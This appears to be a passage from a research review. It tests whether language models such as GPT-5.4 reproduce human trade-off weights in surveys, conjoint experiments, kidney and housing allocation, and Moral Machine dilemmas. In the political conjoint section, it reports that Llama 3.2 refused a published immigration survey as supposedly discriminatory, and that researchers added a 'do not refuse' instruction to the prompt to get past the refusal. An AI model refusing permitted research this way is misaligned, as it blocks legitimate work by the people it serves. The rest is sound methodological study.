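| Longevity, reasoned | 2.02 / 0.89 = 2.27 | +39% to +214% |
| Hardship, direct | 0.87 / 1.27 = 0.68 | −66% to +3% |
| Hardship, reasoned | 1.56 / 0.89 = 1.75 | −19% to +169% |

GPT-5.4's direct answers overstate the value of a longer life by about 45%, and its reasoned answers overstate it by about 127%. If people would give up $1,000 a year for a slightly longer life, the direct answers would imply $1,450 and the reasoned answers $2,270. For hardship at work, the direct answers are about 32% too low and the reasoned answers about 75% too high.

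Relative to income, hardship has about a third less weight in GPT-5.4's direct answers than in people's. The direct coefficient for hardship (0.87) is close to the human one, but income affects the direct answers more strongly than it affects people's.

GPT-5.4 also guesses less than people do. This alone would multiply every direct coefficient by about 1.3 (0.91 / 0.70) and leave the ratios unchanged. The multiple for income is close to 1.3, but the one for longevity is well above it and the one for hardship well below. The direct answers therefore seem to reflect somewhat different priorities as well as greater consistency.

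The reasoned answers contain even fewer guesses, so their income coefficient should be about 1.34, but it is only 0.89. This weak response to income accounts for much of the error. With a coefficient of 1.34, the longevity weight would be about 51% too high instead of 127%.

Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that the direct answers pass their strictest test, because the data are consistent with equal weights. However, the data are also consistent with a longevity weight 90% above the human one. If the best estimate is right, a regulator relying on GPT-5.4's direct answers could approve a safety measure that costs up to 45% more than people think it is worth.

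The test also covers only two weights, because people responded clearly to three of the five attributes and one of those, income, serves as the unit. The direct coefficient for good health was 4.69 times the human one, but this ratio is unreliable because the human estimate was smaller than its own standard error.

The 28 templates allow a broader comparison because each combines a career, family, hobbies and a cause of death. The regression estimates the income value of each combination relative to the average template. A value of 0.5, for example, is equivalent to about a 65% higher income. Abdel Haq and colleagues plotted the model's 28 values against the human ones. Perfect agreement would give a slope of 1. For direct answers the slope was 1.00, although anything from about 0.6 to 1.4 is plausible, and human values accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's. For reasoned answers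 the slope was 1.28 and the share was 58%. GPT-5.4 therefore ranks whole lives much as people do, and matches them more closely when it answers without reasoning.

### Order effects in eight sets of answers

When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its order effect was about five times the human one and in the opposite direction. With reasoning, the effect fell to 1.68 times the human one and was in the same direction as it. The direct answers still gave better weights, because the researchers had randomised the order, so the order effect favoured neither longer lives nor richer ones.

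Abdel Haq and colleagues had tried to limit order effects before the main study. They gave an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, 2,500 pairs in both orders and with four kinds of label. Order mattered most with the labels X and Y and made little difference to the typical pair with A and B, so they used A and B in the main study. GPT-5.4 still showed a large order effect with those letters, so labels that limit order effects in one model may not do so in a later one.

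The pilot also showed that the order of the stories affected GPT-4o more when its preference was weaker. Swapping the order moved its probabilities by about 11 percentage points on average when it had put at least 80% on one story, and by about 28 points when it had put less than 60% on either. Repeating the same prompt without a swap moved them by only 3.5 points.

The researchers also ran the main study on six other OpenAI models. The errors below come from unrounded coefficients, so some differ by a point from those above.

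| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Order effect (people = 1) | Error in longevity weight | Error in hardship weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.36 | 1.68 | +126% | +75% |
| o3 | 0.36 | 1.61 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | −5.15 | +44% | −32% |
| o4-mini | 0.30 | −4.47 | +21% | +65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.63 | −5% | +20% |
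| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | 0.51 | −51% | −45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 3.45 | −72% | +34% |

Neither a small order effect nor high agreement with people's choices guaranteed weights close to people's. GPT-4.1 mini had one of the smallest order effects, but its weight on longevity was only half the human one. GPT-5.4 with reasoning tied for the highest correlation with people's choices but had the largest error on longevity. GPT-4o had one of the lowest correlations but the smallest errors on both weights. This may be partly luck, since the intervals are wide.

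Abdel Haq and colleagues say that GPT-4.1 and o3 gave results broadly similar to GPT-5.4's, while the two smallest GPT models did worse. For longevity, the best estimates range from about a quarter of the human weight to more than twice that weight. Without the human survey, a researcher could not have known which estimate to trust.

### Direct and reasoned answers

Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions of people's choices but worsened its estimates of how much weight people give to each feature of a story. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking parts of a story, which often decide the choice. Income and age at death appear in every story and differ only by degree, and people may weigh them more by feeling than by deliberation. The published summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning partly fit this explanation. They read like lists of pros and cons,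 with a higher income and a stable marriage on one side and a hard childhood and an early death on the other. But they mention income and age at death, so the model did not ignore them.

The explanation remains untested, and the two kinds of answer also differ in how the researchers obtained them. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it had to complete a sentence the researchers had begun, but it didn't have to do this when it reasoned. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compares asking a model for just the answer with forcing an answer by starting it for the model and cutting the model off after a few words. For the most accurate of the 36 models, written reasoning raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the requested answers and by 16 points over the forced ones. The tests had correct answers, so they don't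 show how forcing affects preferences.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar disadvantage of reasoning across a much wider range of tasks. The study tested how well open-weight models predict the answers of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Models trained to reason or to follow instructions predicted these answers slightly less well than the same models before that training, when they had only learned to continue text. The gap was wider in newer generations of models. This may be partly because the later training rewards correct answers, while people rely on rules of thumb. Abdel Haq and colleagues did not test any models without the later training, because such models may not answer two-option questions consistently.

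GPT-5.4 showed a smaller order effect in its reasoned answers, but other studies show that this is not a general benefit of reasoning. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found no significant difference between GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and with medium reasoning in how well it matched where people first clicked in a user-experience test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models explain themselves before making economic choices. The estimated position bias grew in all four models and changed direction in one. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. The effect on the models' estimated risk aversion was mixed.

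Researchers may soon be unable to choose between the two modes. Ariel and colleagues report that flagship models no longer let users turn reasoning off, and GPT-5.4's better weights came from answers given without reasoning.

### Adding details about the respondent

Abdel Haq and colleagues first asked GPT-5.4 to answer as an American adult, with no other personal details. They then repeated the study with each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children in the prompt. In a further version, they added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes, including how important it is to live a long life and to be financially comfortable.

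| | No details | Demographics | Demographics and attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the person's choice, direct | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with the person's choice, reasoned | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Error in longevity weight, direct | +44% | +61% | +35% |
| Error in longevity weight, reasoned | +126% | +95% | +64% |
| Error in hardship weight, direct | −32% | −16% | −25% |
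| Error in hardship weight, reasoned | +75% | +44% | −53% |

GPT-5.4 used the personal details, since adding them changed its choices more than repeating the question did. But the changes rarely brought its choices closer to those of the person described. Adding only demographics left the correlations almost unchanged, while adding attitudes slightly improved the direct answers and made the reasoned ones worse. Some weights improved, but the values of the 28 templates moved further from the human ones in all four versions with added details.

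Binz and colleagues found similar results. They gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and sometimes clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, but this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted individuals.

Giving a model much more detail about a person improves its predictions a little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its new answers with that person's across 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with demographics only and 0.734 with no personal information, while random answers scored 0.629. The full record improved the correlation between people's answers and the model's by more, from 0.15 with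 demographics only to 0.20, compared with 0.08 with no personal information.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), the data set behind these simulated people, provides a human benchmark. When its participants answered some of the questions again, their accuracy on a similar measure was about 0.82. Those questions differed from the ones behind the 0.75 figure, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, neither this study nor the life-story survey supports using a model to estimate how trade-off weights differ between people.

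## Published political choice experiments repeated with simulated respondents

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues repeated six published conjoint experiments with simulated respondents, covering a wider range of subjects than the life-story survey. People in the original experiments chose between climate agreements, immigrants, housing developments, groups of climate migrants and political candidates. Some experiments had several versions, such as one about Congress and one about the presidency, making 13 set-ups in all.

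For each simulated respondent, the model received a real respondent's demographics (for example, a 35-year-old man in California with a college education, a middle income and centrist politics) and the same pairs of profiles that person saw. The model gave its choice before its reasons, so these answers are closer to GPT-5.4's direct answers than to its reasoned ones. The prompt also told the model not to refuse, because Llama 3.2 had at first treated the immigration survey as promoting discrimination.

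The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), all cheap or old by the time the paper appeared in September 2026. Hung and colleagues wanted to test what most researchers can afford, and dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because long reasoning costs more. They ran all 13 set-ups at a temperature of 0.5 and ten of them at 0 and 1 as well, for a total of 165 runs across the five models.

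### Attribute shares, whole profiles and individual choices

The easiest test compares human and simulated choices one attribute at a time. For example, if 60% of the immigrants people chose were women, about 60% of those the model chose should be women too. Hung and colleagues measured the gap between the human and simulated shares with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. To pass, a model needed a distance below 0.3 and a correlation above 0.7 between the two sets. Every model met both criteria in all 13 set-ups.

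Almost any respondent would pass the first test, which uses distance. If people chose women 60% of the time and a model chose them 40% of the time, their preferences would be opposite, but the distance would be only 0.14. Choosing by coin toss would give a distance of 0.07. The correlation test is also easy to pass when attributes have different numbers of levels. Whoever is choosing, shares are near 50% for an attribute with two levels and near 10% for one with ten, so the model's shares can correlate with people's even when their preferences don't.

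A harder test is whether the model chose the same combinations of attributes as people did. Hung and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many attributes would have to change to turn the profiles people chose into the ones the model chose. To allow for chance, they shuffled respondents between the human and simulated groups 2,000 times and recalculated the distance each time. In 121 of the 165 runs (73%), the real distance was unusually large compared with the shuffled distances.

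The strictest test compares each simulated respondent with the person it was modelled on. The score is roughly the share of matching choices, and no model reached the required 0.7 in any set-up with the necessary data. But 0.7 is close to the best any predictor could do. When Clayton and colleagues reran these experiments with new people, respondents repeated their own choices only 77% of the time on average. In the life-story survey, a predictor that knew nothing about the individual could reach only about 71%. The scores are a good reason not to use a model to predict one person's choices, though another human might also have failed the test.

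### Signs and sizes

The remaining tests compare AMCEs, the usual results of a conjoint experiment. Hung and colleagues set four requirements:

- **Sign:** the model's AMCE has the same sign as the human one for more than 70% of attribute levels.
- **Pattern:** the two sets of AMCEs correlate at more than 0.7, even at the low end of the 95% interval.
- **Typical error:** the root mean squared difference is below 5 percentage points. This is generous, because 5 points is also the median AMCE in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments.
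- **Coverage:** more than 70% of the model's AMCEs fall inside the human 95% intervals. By chance alone, a second human sample of the same size would put about 83% of its estimates there.

The models usually met the sign requirement or came close. They often missed the 5-point limit and rarely met the coverage requirement. The table gives the results that differed most between experiments.

| Experiment (set-ups) | Whole profiles | AMCEs |
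|---|---|---|
| Climate agreements (1) | All models fail | Signs and pattern match well, sizes far off |
| Immigrants (1) | All models fail | Signs and pattern match well, smallest errors but still above 5 points |
| Housing (1) | All models fail | Sizes far off |
| Climate migrants (2) | All models pass | Weak correlation in the American set-up |
| Candidates' sex (2) | All pass at temperature 0.5, three fail in places at others | Weak correlation |
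| Women in politics (6) | All fail except Llama 3.2, mainly at temperature 0.5 | Signs mostly match |

The two experiments with the best-matching AMCEs failed the whole-profile test, while some with weak correlations passed, probably because the test can miss real differences when data are sparse. In the experiment on candidates' sex, almost every chosen profile was unique. The climate experiment had 34,000 choices spread over about 2,800 different agreements, which makes differences much easier to detect. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of a mismatch than a pass is of a match. Llama 3.2 was also the worst model at matching individual choices, so it may have passed because its choices were noisy rather than human-like.

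Weak correlations are harder to justify, because the human results were similar across samples. Clayton and colleagues compared 170 AMCEs from the original experiments and two others with those from their new respondents, and found a median correlation of 0.9 within an experiment.

### What a wrong size does to a weight

The climate experiment has the clearest mismatch between sign and size. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012), an early draft of the study, describes how 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between agreements. The agreements differed in household cost, the number of participating countries, sanctions for missing targets and three other attributes.

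The table shows some of the human AMCEs in percentage points, next to those of two invented models. Model A doubles every effect. Model B doubles the effects of cost and halves the rest.

| Change to the agreement | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1% of GDP instead of 0.5% | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| Cost of 2% of GDP instead of 0.5% | −25 | −50 | −50 |
| 80 countries instead of 20 | +9 | +18 | +4.5 |
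| 160 countries instead of 20 | +15 | +30 | +7.5 |
| Medium sanctions instead of none | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| High sanctions instead of none | −5 | −10 | −2.5 |
| *Correlation with people* | | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| *Typical error* | | 13 | 12 |

Both models get every sign and the whole rank order right, but both badly fail the typical-error test. Their weights also differ greatly. For people, 60 more countries add 9 points and an extra cost of 0.5% of GDP takes away 10. People would therefore accept a cost of about 0.45% of GDP for those countries, or about $48 a month for an average American household at the draft's conversion rate. Model A's weights imply the same $48, while Model B's imply $12, even though Model B's typical error is slightly smaller.

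A government that relied on model B would think voters were willing to pay only a quarter of the real amount for a broader agreement, and might reject an agreement that voters would support. Hung and colleagues did not calculate ratios between AMCEs, so their results can't show which of the invented models the real models resemble.

Some of the mismatch could be harmless, because random errors in people's answers would produce a mismatch even if the model gave every attribute the right weight. Clayton and colleagues show that if people report the opposite of their true preference with probability t, every AMCE shrinks to 1 − 2t times its true value. This holds if t doesn't depend on the profiles, and they found no evidence that it does in realistic experiments. A repeat rate of 77% implies a t of about 13%, which shrinks AMCEs to about 0.73 times their true values. A model with the same preferences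 as people but no random errors would then have AMCEs 36% larger than theirs. For the six effects in the table, this alone produces a typical error of 4.8 points, nearly the whole allowance.

Other mismatches would distort the weights. Hung and colleagues suspect that models replace a range of opinions with the most common one. Suppose 60% of people decide mainly on cost and 40% mainly on how many countries take part. If every simulated respondent follows the majority, the effect of cost grows and the effect of participation almost disappears, much as in model B.

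High correlations are also common in simpler experiments, and they have the same weakness. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real effects. Doubling every prediction would leave that correlation unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the predicted effects were the right size.

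### Differences between groups

Political scientists often calculate AMCEs within groups to see whether an attribute matters more to one group than another, such as whether renters and homeowners respond differently to a new housing block. The models did worse on these than on the overall AMCEs. The signs often matched those from human respondents about 70% of the time, but correlations and effect sizes varied widely.

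The housing experiment had some of the worst results. In one version of the test, the median correlation between the human and simulated AMCEs was below zero. The experiment was designed to find out when renters behave like homeowners, and the models failed on that question. Missing information about which profiles had appeared together may explain part of this failure.

Differences between groups of human respondents are also less reliable than overall averages. If one group answers more carelessly than another, its AMCEs shrink more. Clayton and colleagues note that this can exaggerate, hide or reverse a difference between the groups.

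In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) found a similar pattern outside conjoint research when they repeated an experiment on how accurate people think information is. Models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes of the effects, and how they changed with other factors, varied between models.

### Changing the model or the temperature

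Hung and colleagues calculated a stability ratio to see how much the estimates depend on the choice of model. The ratio is the spread of estimates across models divided by their typical standard error.

Suppose the estimated effect of fluent English is 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 percentage points in five models, each with a standard error of 1.5. The standard deviation of these estimates is 6.3. Removing sampling error leaves 6.1 (the square root of 6.3² − 1.5²), so the ratio of the spread between models to the standard error is about 4. A researcher who used only the middle model would report 10 points, give or take 3, and the other four estimates would fall outside that range.

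When Hung and colleagues compared models, many ratios in every experiment were above 1, and some were far above it. Changing a single model's temperature usually mattered much less. In the experiments on women in politics, the median ratio for temperature was close to zero, although many individual ratios were too uncertain to rule out values above 1. Hung and colleagues had also planned to test a temperature of 1.5, but GPT-4o sometimes produced hundreds of lines of random text at that setting.

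Simulating more respondents raises the ratio, because it shrinks the standard error without bringing the models' results closer together. It also narrows the reported margin of error, which makes the result look more reliable than it is.

Including a model as small as Llama 3.2 probably widened the spread, but dropping the weakest model wouldn't easily fix this, because no model was consistently best. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, also found large differences between 18 models that predicted Americans' views on policy, and severe sensitivity to prompt wording. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, compared 252 ways of setting up a simulated sample and found that a few defensible decisions could dramatically change how well it matched human data. A researcher who tries several set-ups can therefore,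 even unintentionally, pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

### Results the models may already have read

All six experiments were published and widely cited before Hung and colleagues tested the models, so the findings were probably in the training data. A model that recalled them would give answers closer to the human ones. Hung and colleagues therefore describe the overall results as an upper bound and expect the same models to do worse on an unpublished experiment.

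The models may plausibly have remembered the published results, but this was not tested. A model that remembered only a paper's main finding would get the signs of the effects right and their sizes wrong, which fits the climate results. A model that understood politics well but answered more consistently than people would do the same.

Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the upper bound also doesn't apply to better models. A newer model might do better because it predicts people more accurately or because its training data included more text about these experiments, and a high score wouldn't show which. A fair test needs human answers that can't have been in the training data, as in the life-story survey. Hung and colleagues suggest running the simulation alongside a new experiment, before its results become public.

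### Newer models on simpler questions

Recent tests of stronger models have mostly used ordinary survey questions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans. With reasoning switched off, the models chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. Their answers differed from the human ones by 23 to 31 percentage points on average.

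GPT-6-sol often gave nearly every profile the same opinion. On a question about work and family, all 640 profiles chose a position that 61% of people supported. This may be partly because Jang and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which turns a slight leaning into a unanimous answer, but the average gap was still 31 points at a temperature of 1. Such answers reveal little about trade-off weights, as do unanimous choices of full health over a mild cold.

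The models were no better than chance at predicting the direction of differences between groups. When one group of Koreans supported a position more than another did, GPT-6-sol's profiles differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. None of the other models got more than half right. Adding age, sex, education and region to the prompt reduced GPT-6-sol's average gap from 41 points to 30, but adding a full life story did not reduce it further.

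The Pew Research Center's simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups in the United States and made some answers look almost universal, as Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults, according to Smith (2026) in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*.

Reasoning may not solve these problems. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 American adults. Switching to GPT-5 with reasoning and adding information about voter turnout and attitudes did not reliably improve accuracy, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 percentage points. Verasight, the polling company that published the report, has a commercial interest in surveys of real people, but the report's results agree with Pew's.

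## Choosing between people: kidneys, housing aid and traffic dilemmas

Hospitals and housing services often have to help one person instead of another. Researchers have asked members of the public to choose between two people in such cases, and other researchers have since asked language models the same questions. These questions are harder to use than questions about products or policies, because many people would rather not choose and because it isn't obvious whose choices should count.

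### How people rank kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney doesn't suit them. Kidney exchanges let these patients swap donors, using an algorithm that looks for the largest number of transplants. When several sets of swaps tie for the largest number, the exchange must decide which patients to favour. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tested a way to base that decision on public opinion.

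The researchers first asked 100 people online which characteristics should count. The most common answers were age, health habits and general health. Another 289 people then chose between eight invented patients, shown in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk, before diagnosis, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness.

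Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices. People most favoured the 30-year-old light drinker with no other illness. Making this patient 70 lowered the log-odds of being chosen by 2.7, while heavy drinking lowered them by 2.3 and cancer by 1.4. The scores imply that about 60% of people would choose a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker if neither had cancer. If the younger patient also had cancer, about two-thirds would choose the older one.

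In a simulated exchange, using the scores to break ties matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst, while the overall share of patients matched stayed at about 62%. Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) in the same order, and the results barely changed. In this use of pairwise choices, errors in the size of a model respondent's weights would therefore do unusually little harm, as long as the model put the eight patients in the right order.

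People's views are less settled than a single ranking suggests. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about similar choices. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure about their decisions. Ten used rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent, such as counting a characteristic only beyond some threshold.

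### Language models and the same patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put questions from three human studies to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All of these are now old. The first set had 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, daily drinks, number of dependants or some combination of these. Each model answered the whole series 60 times.

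When only age or drinking differed, the models generally favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less predictable about dependants. People favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o agreed with people when only the number of dependants differed, but not when age and drinking differed too.

Describing the second patient first changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in five of the 14 pairs, but it never changed the choice of Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five reversals were in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependants, and the models' preferences also differed most from people's in these pairs.

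The models then ranked Freedman and colleagues' eight patients. All agreed with people on the top two and the bottom two, but many put drinking ahead of age in the middle. Only two Gemini models reproduced the whole human order. Breaking ties in a kidney exchange requires only the right order, but most of the models got part of it wrong and so would break some ties differently from the public.

Some models based every choice on one attribute. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Such uniform answers put no upper limit on the attribute's weight. Llama 3.3's choices, for example, show that heavy drinking counted for more than a 40-year age difference, the largest in the questions, but not how much more.

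These priorities also depended on whether the models had their earlier answers in the conversation. Normally they did, as people would remember theirs. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever appeared as "Patient A" when a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same health. People are split roughly 60 to 40 on this kind of pair, which is the most useful for finding how many years of age offset a drinking habit.

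In most models, two of the 14 choices reversed at temperatures of 0 and 2 compared with 1. The answers look as if someone had swapped the results for two questions, one about drinking and one about dependants, so a labelling error is more likely than a real effect of temperature.

Another set of questions included pairs of patients that earlier research had found to divide people. When one patient was better on every count, more than 90% of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and so did the models. On the divisive pairs, most models often chose the patient that the majority of people had rejected. These models gave more weight to the years a transplant would add and to working hours afterwards, while people gave more weight to time already spent waiting.

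Dickerson and colleagues also trained four small open-weight models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each person. Qwen 3 14B's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, which is about the rate at which people repeat their own choices in conjoint experiments. But a decision tree, a much simpler statistical method, reached 78% with the same training data. Once the researchers had nearly 4,000 human choices, the language model no longer improved the predictions.

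### Ranking households for housing aid

American housing services use questionnaires to score how vulnerable homeless households are, and caseworkers then decide who gets the most intensive help. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could rank these households.

The study began with ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment with 458 online participants. One household in each pair would get long-term housing with support and the other a place in an emergency shelter. Respondents could favour the household more likely to become homeless again, because its need was greater, or the one less likely to, because the help might achieve more.

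Eight models given only facts such as income and disability followed neither principle consistently, and neither did people. Each model usually made the same choice when given the same pair again, but switched principles between pairs. When given only predicted risks, each model followed one principle consistently, as people did. All except GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the lower-risk household. The resemblance is fairly loose, because a model can follow the same general pattern as people while choosing different households.

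Pokharel and colleagues next used real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis. To keep the data confidential, they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, on their own computers. They had each model compare about 40% of all possible pairs, built a ranking from the results, and then repeated both steps once.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
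|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between Llama's two rankings | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Correlation between DeepSeek's two rankings | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Predicting who got intensive help: existing vulnerability score | 69% | 53% | 51% |
| Predicting who got intensive help: Llama | 62% | 52–54% | 51–53% |
| Predicting who got intensive help: DeepSeek | 51–52% | 51–54% | 51–54% |

The percentages are the chance that a household that received intensive help ranks above one that didn't, so 50% is no better than guessing.

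Each single adult took part in about 130 comparisons per run, enough for even a modest but steady preference to produce similar rankings both times. Yet the correlations between rankings were low. A rough calculation suggests that Llama's underlying chance of choosing most of these adults was within about six percentage points of 50%. Choices that depended mainly on position could produce the same result if the order of the households varied.

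The existing score predicted caseworkers' decisions clearly better than the models only for single adults, 68 of whom received intensive help. For families and young people, nothing predicted the decisions well. The decisions are also an imperfect standard, because they may reflect discretion that the questionnaires don't capture.

The ranking task had much longer questionnaires than the first task, and its models were much smaller than most of those in the first task. Either difference could explain the inconsistency, so the results don't show that models handle simple pairs well and fail on real cases.

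### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. By 2018 it had collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the age, sex and number of the people at risk, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. For each factor, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which measures how much that factor changed the probability of being spared, averaged over the other factors.

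Takemoto (2023) gave the same kind of scenario to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models mostly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but the strength of their preferences differed considerably from people's.

A much larger replication followed in Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. It covered 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Ordinary models answered 10,000 scenarios and reasoning models 5,000. Takemoto then measured how far each model's nine AMCEs were from the human ones:

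distance = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²)

Larger models' judgements were closer to people's. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%, although size accounted for only half of the variation. According to one of Takemoto's fitted models, the typical distance is about 1.1 at 10 billion parameters, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at 1,000 billion. If a distance of 0.7 is spread evenly over nine factors, each AMCE is off by about 24 percentage points, compared with the limit of 5 points in the political science replications.

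Reasoning also helped, but mainly in small models. Takemoto's estimates imply that it reduces the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and has no benefit at around 550 billion. Newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size. The sizes of proprietary models such as GPT and Claude are outside estimates, because their developers don't publish them.

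The distance can hide a large error on one factor. In the invented example below, model A's AMCE is 10 points too high on all nine factors. Model B is exactly right on eight but 30 points too low on legal crossing.

| | AMCE of sparing more people | AMCE of sparing legal crossers | Distance | Legality relative to numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 35 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Model A | 60 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
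| Model B | 50 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Both models are equally far from human judgements, but model B gives legal crossing only a seventh of the weight that people do. A car designer who relied on model B would largely ignore whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

As in the political science experiments, the distance can be large even when the weights are right, because a model answers more consistently than people. The distance also cannot reveal cycles, such as the one Chawla and colleagues found among Moral Machine characters.

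### When respondents would rather not choose

In the first kidney questions, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority choice for the pair. The models went against their own usual choice in 0.2% to 6.2% of answers. The human figure includes disagreement between people, while the model figures show only how much one model varies. A planner who treated repeated answers from one model as a sample of the public would therefore greatly overestimate consensus.

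Dickerson and colleagues then let respondents toss a coin instead of choosing a patient. People did this far more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that used the coin most. The models also rarely avoided choosing in other ways, such as saying that they needed more information or that both patients deserved the kidney.

Training on human answers made the small models toss a coin more often, but often on the wrong questions. More than 60% of their coin tosses were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and the models chose a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

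Newer models may favour one option even more strongly. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that larger and more recent models, including GPT-5.1, have more extreme choice probabilities in moral scenarios than older models such as Llama 2.

Models can often decline to choose when the question is more abstract. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends", they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. "Depends" is a reasonable answer here because the questions gave no context, unlike the kidney questions, which described two particular patients.

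Mahajan and colleagues also compared these abstract rankings of values with the rankings implied by choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When the largest Llama 3.1 model had to choose every time, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those responses. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because few decisive answers remained. The study examined the models' own values and did not compare them with human judgements, but it shows how much a result can depend on which answers a model is allowed to give.

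Forcing an answer can also change a trade-off weight. Suppose a respondent compares a younger heavy drinker with an older light drinker. She prefers the light drinker if the age gap is under 5 years and the younger patient if it is over 15. In between, she has no preference. The estimated weight then depends on how she answers the questions in the middle:

- **If she guesses**, her choices are evenly split in the middle range, and heavy drinking appears to be worth about 10 years of age.
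- **If she falls back on the lighter drinker**, it appears to be worth 15 years.
- **If she falls back on the younger patient**, it appears to be worth 5 years.

If the order is random, always choosing the first patient has the same effect as guessing. Consistently falling back on one attribute is more harmful, because it looks like a firm preference and more data won't remove it. Dropping her "equal" answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the remaining choices fit any weight between 5 and 15 years equally well. Treating those answers as evidence that the two options are close in value is better.

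### Which people to compare models with

All these comparisons depend on whose answers are used as the human judgements. Freedman and colleagues surveyed online workers and warned against using the resulting weights in a real kidney exchange without involving patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Takemoto notes that Moral Machine participants were mostly from Western countries.

Keswani and colleagues cite research in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. In another study they cite, kidney specialists prioritized patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. A model that matches the public on these questions may therefore disagree with doctors, and vice versa.

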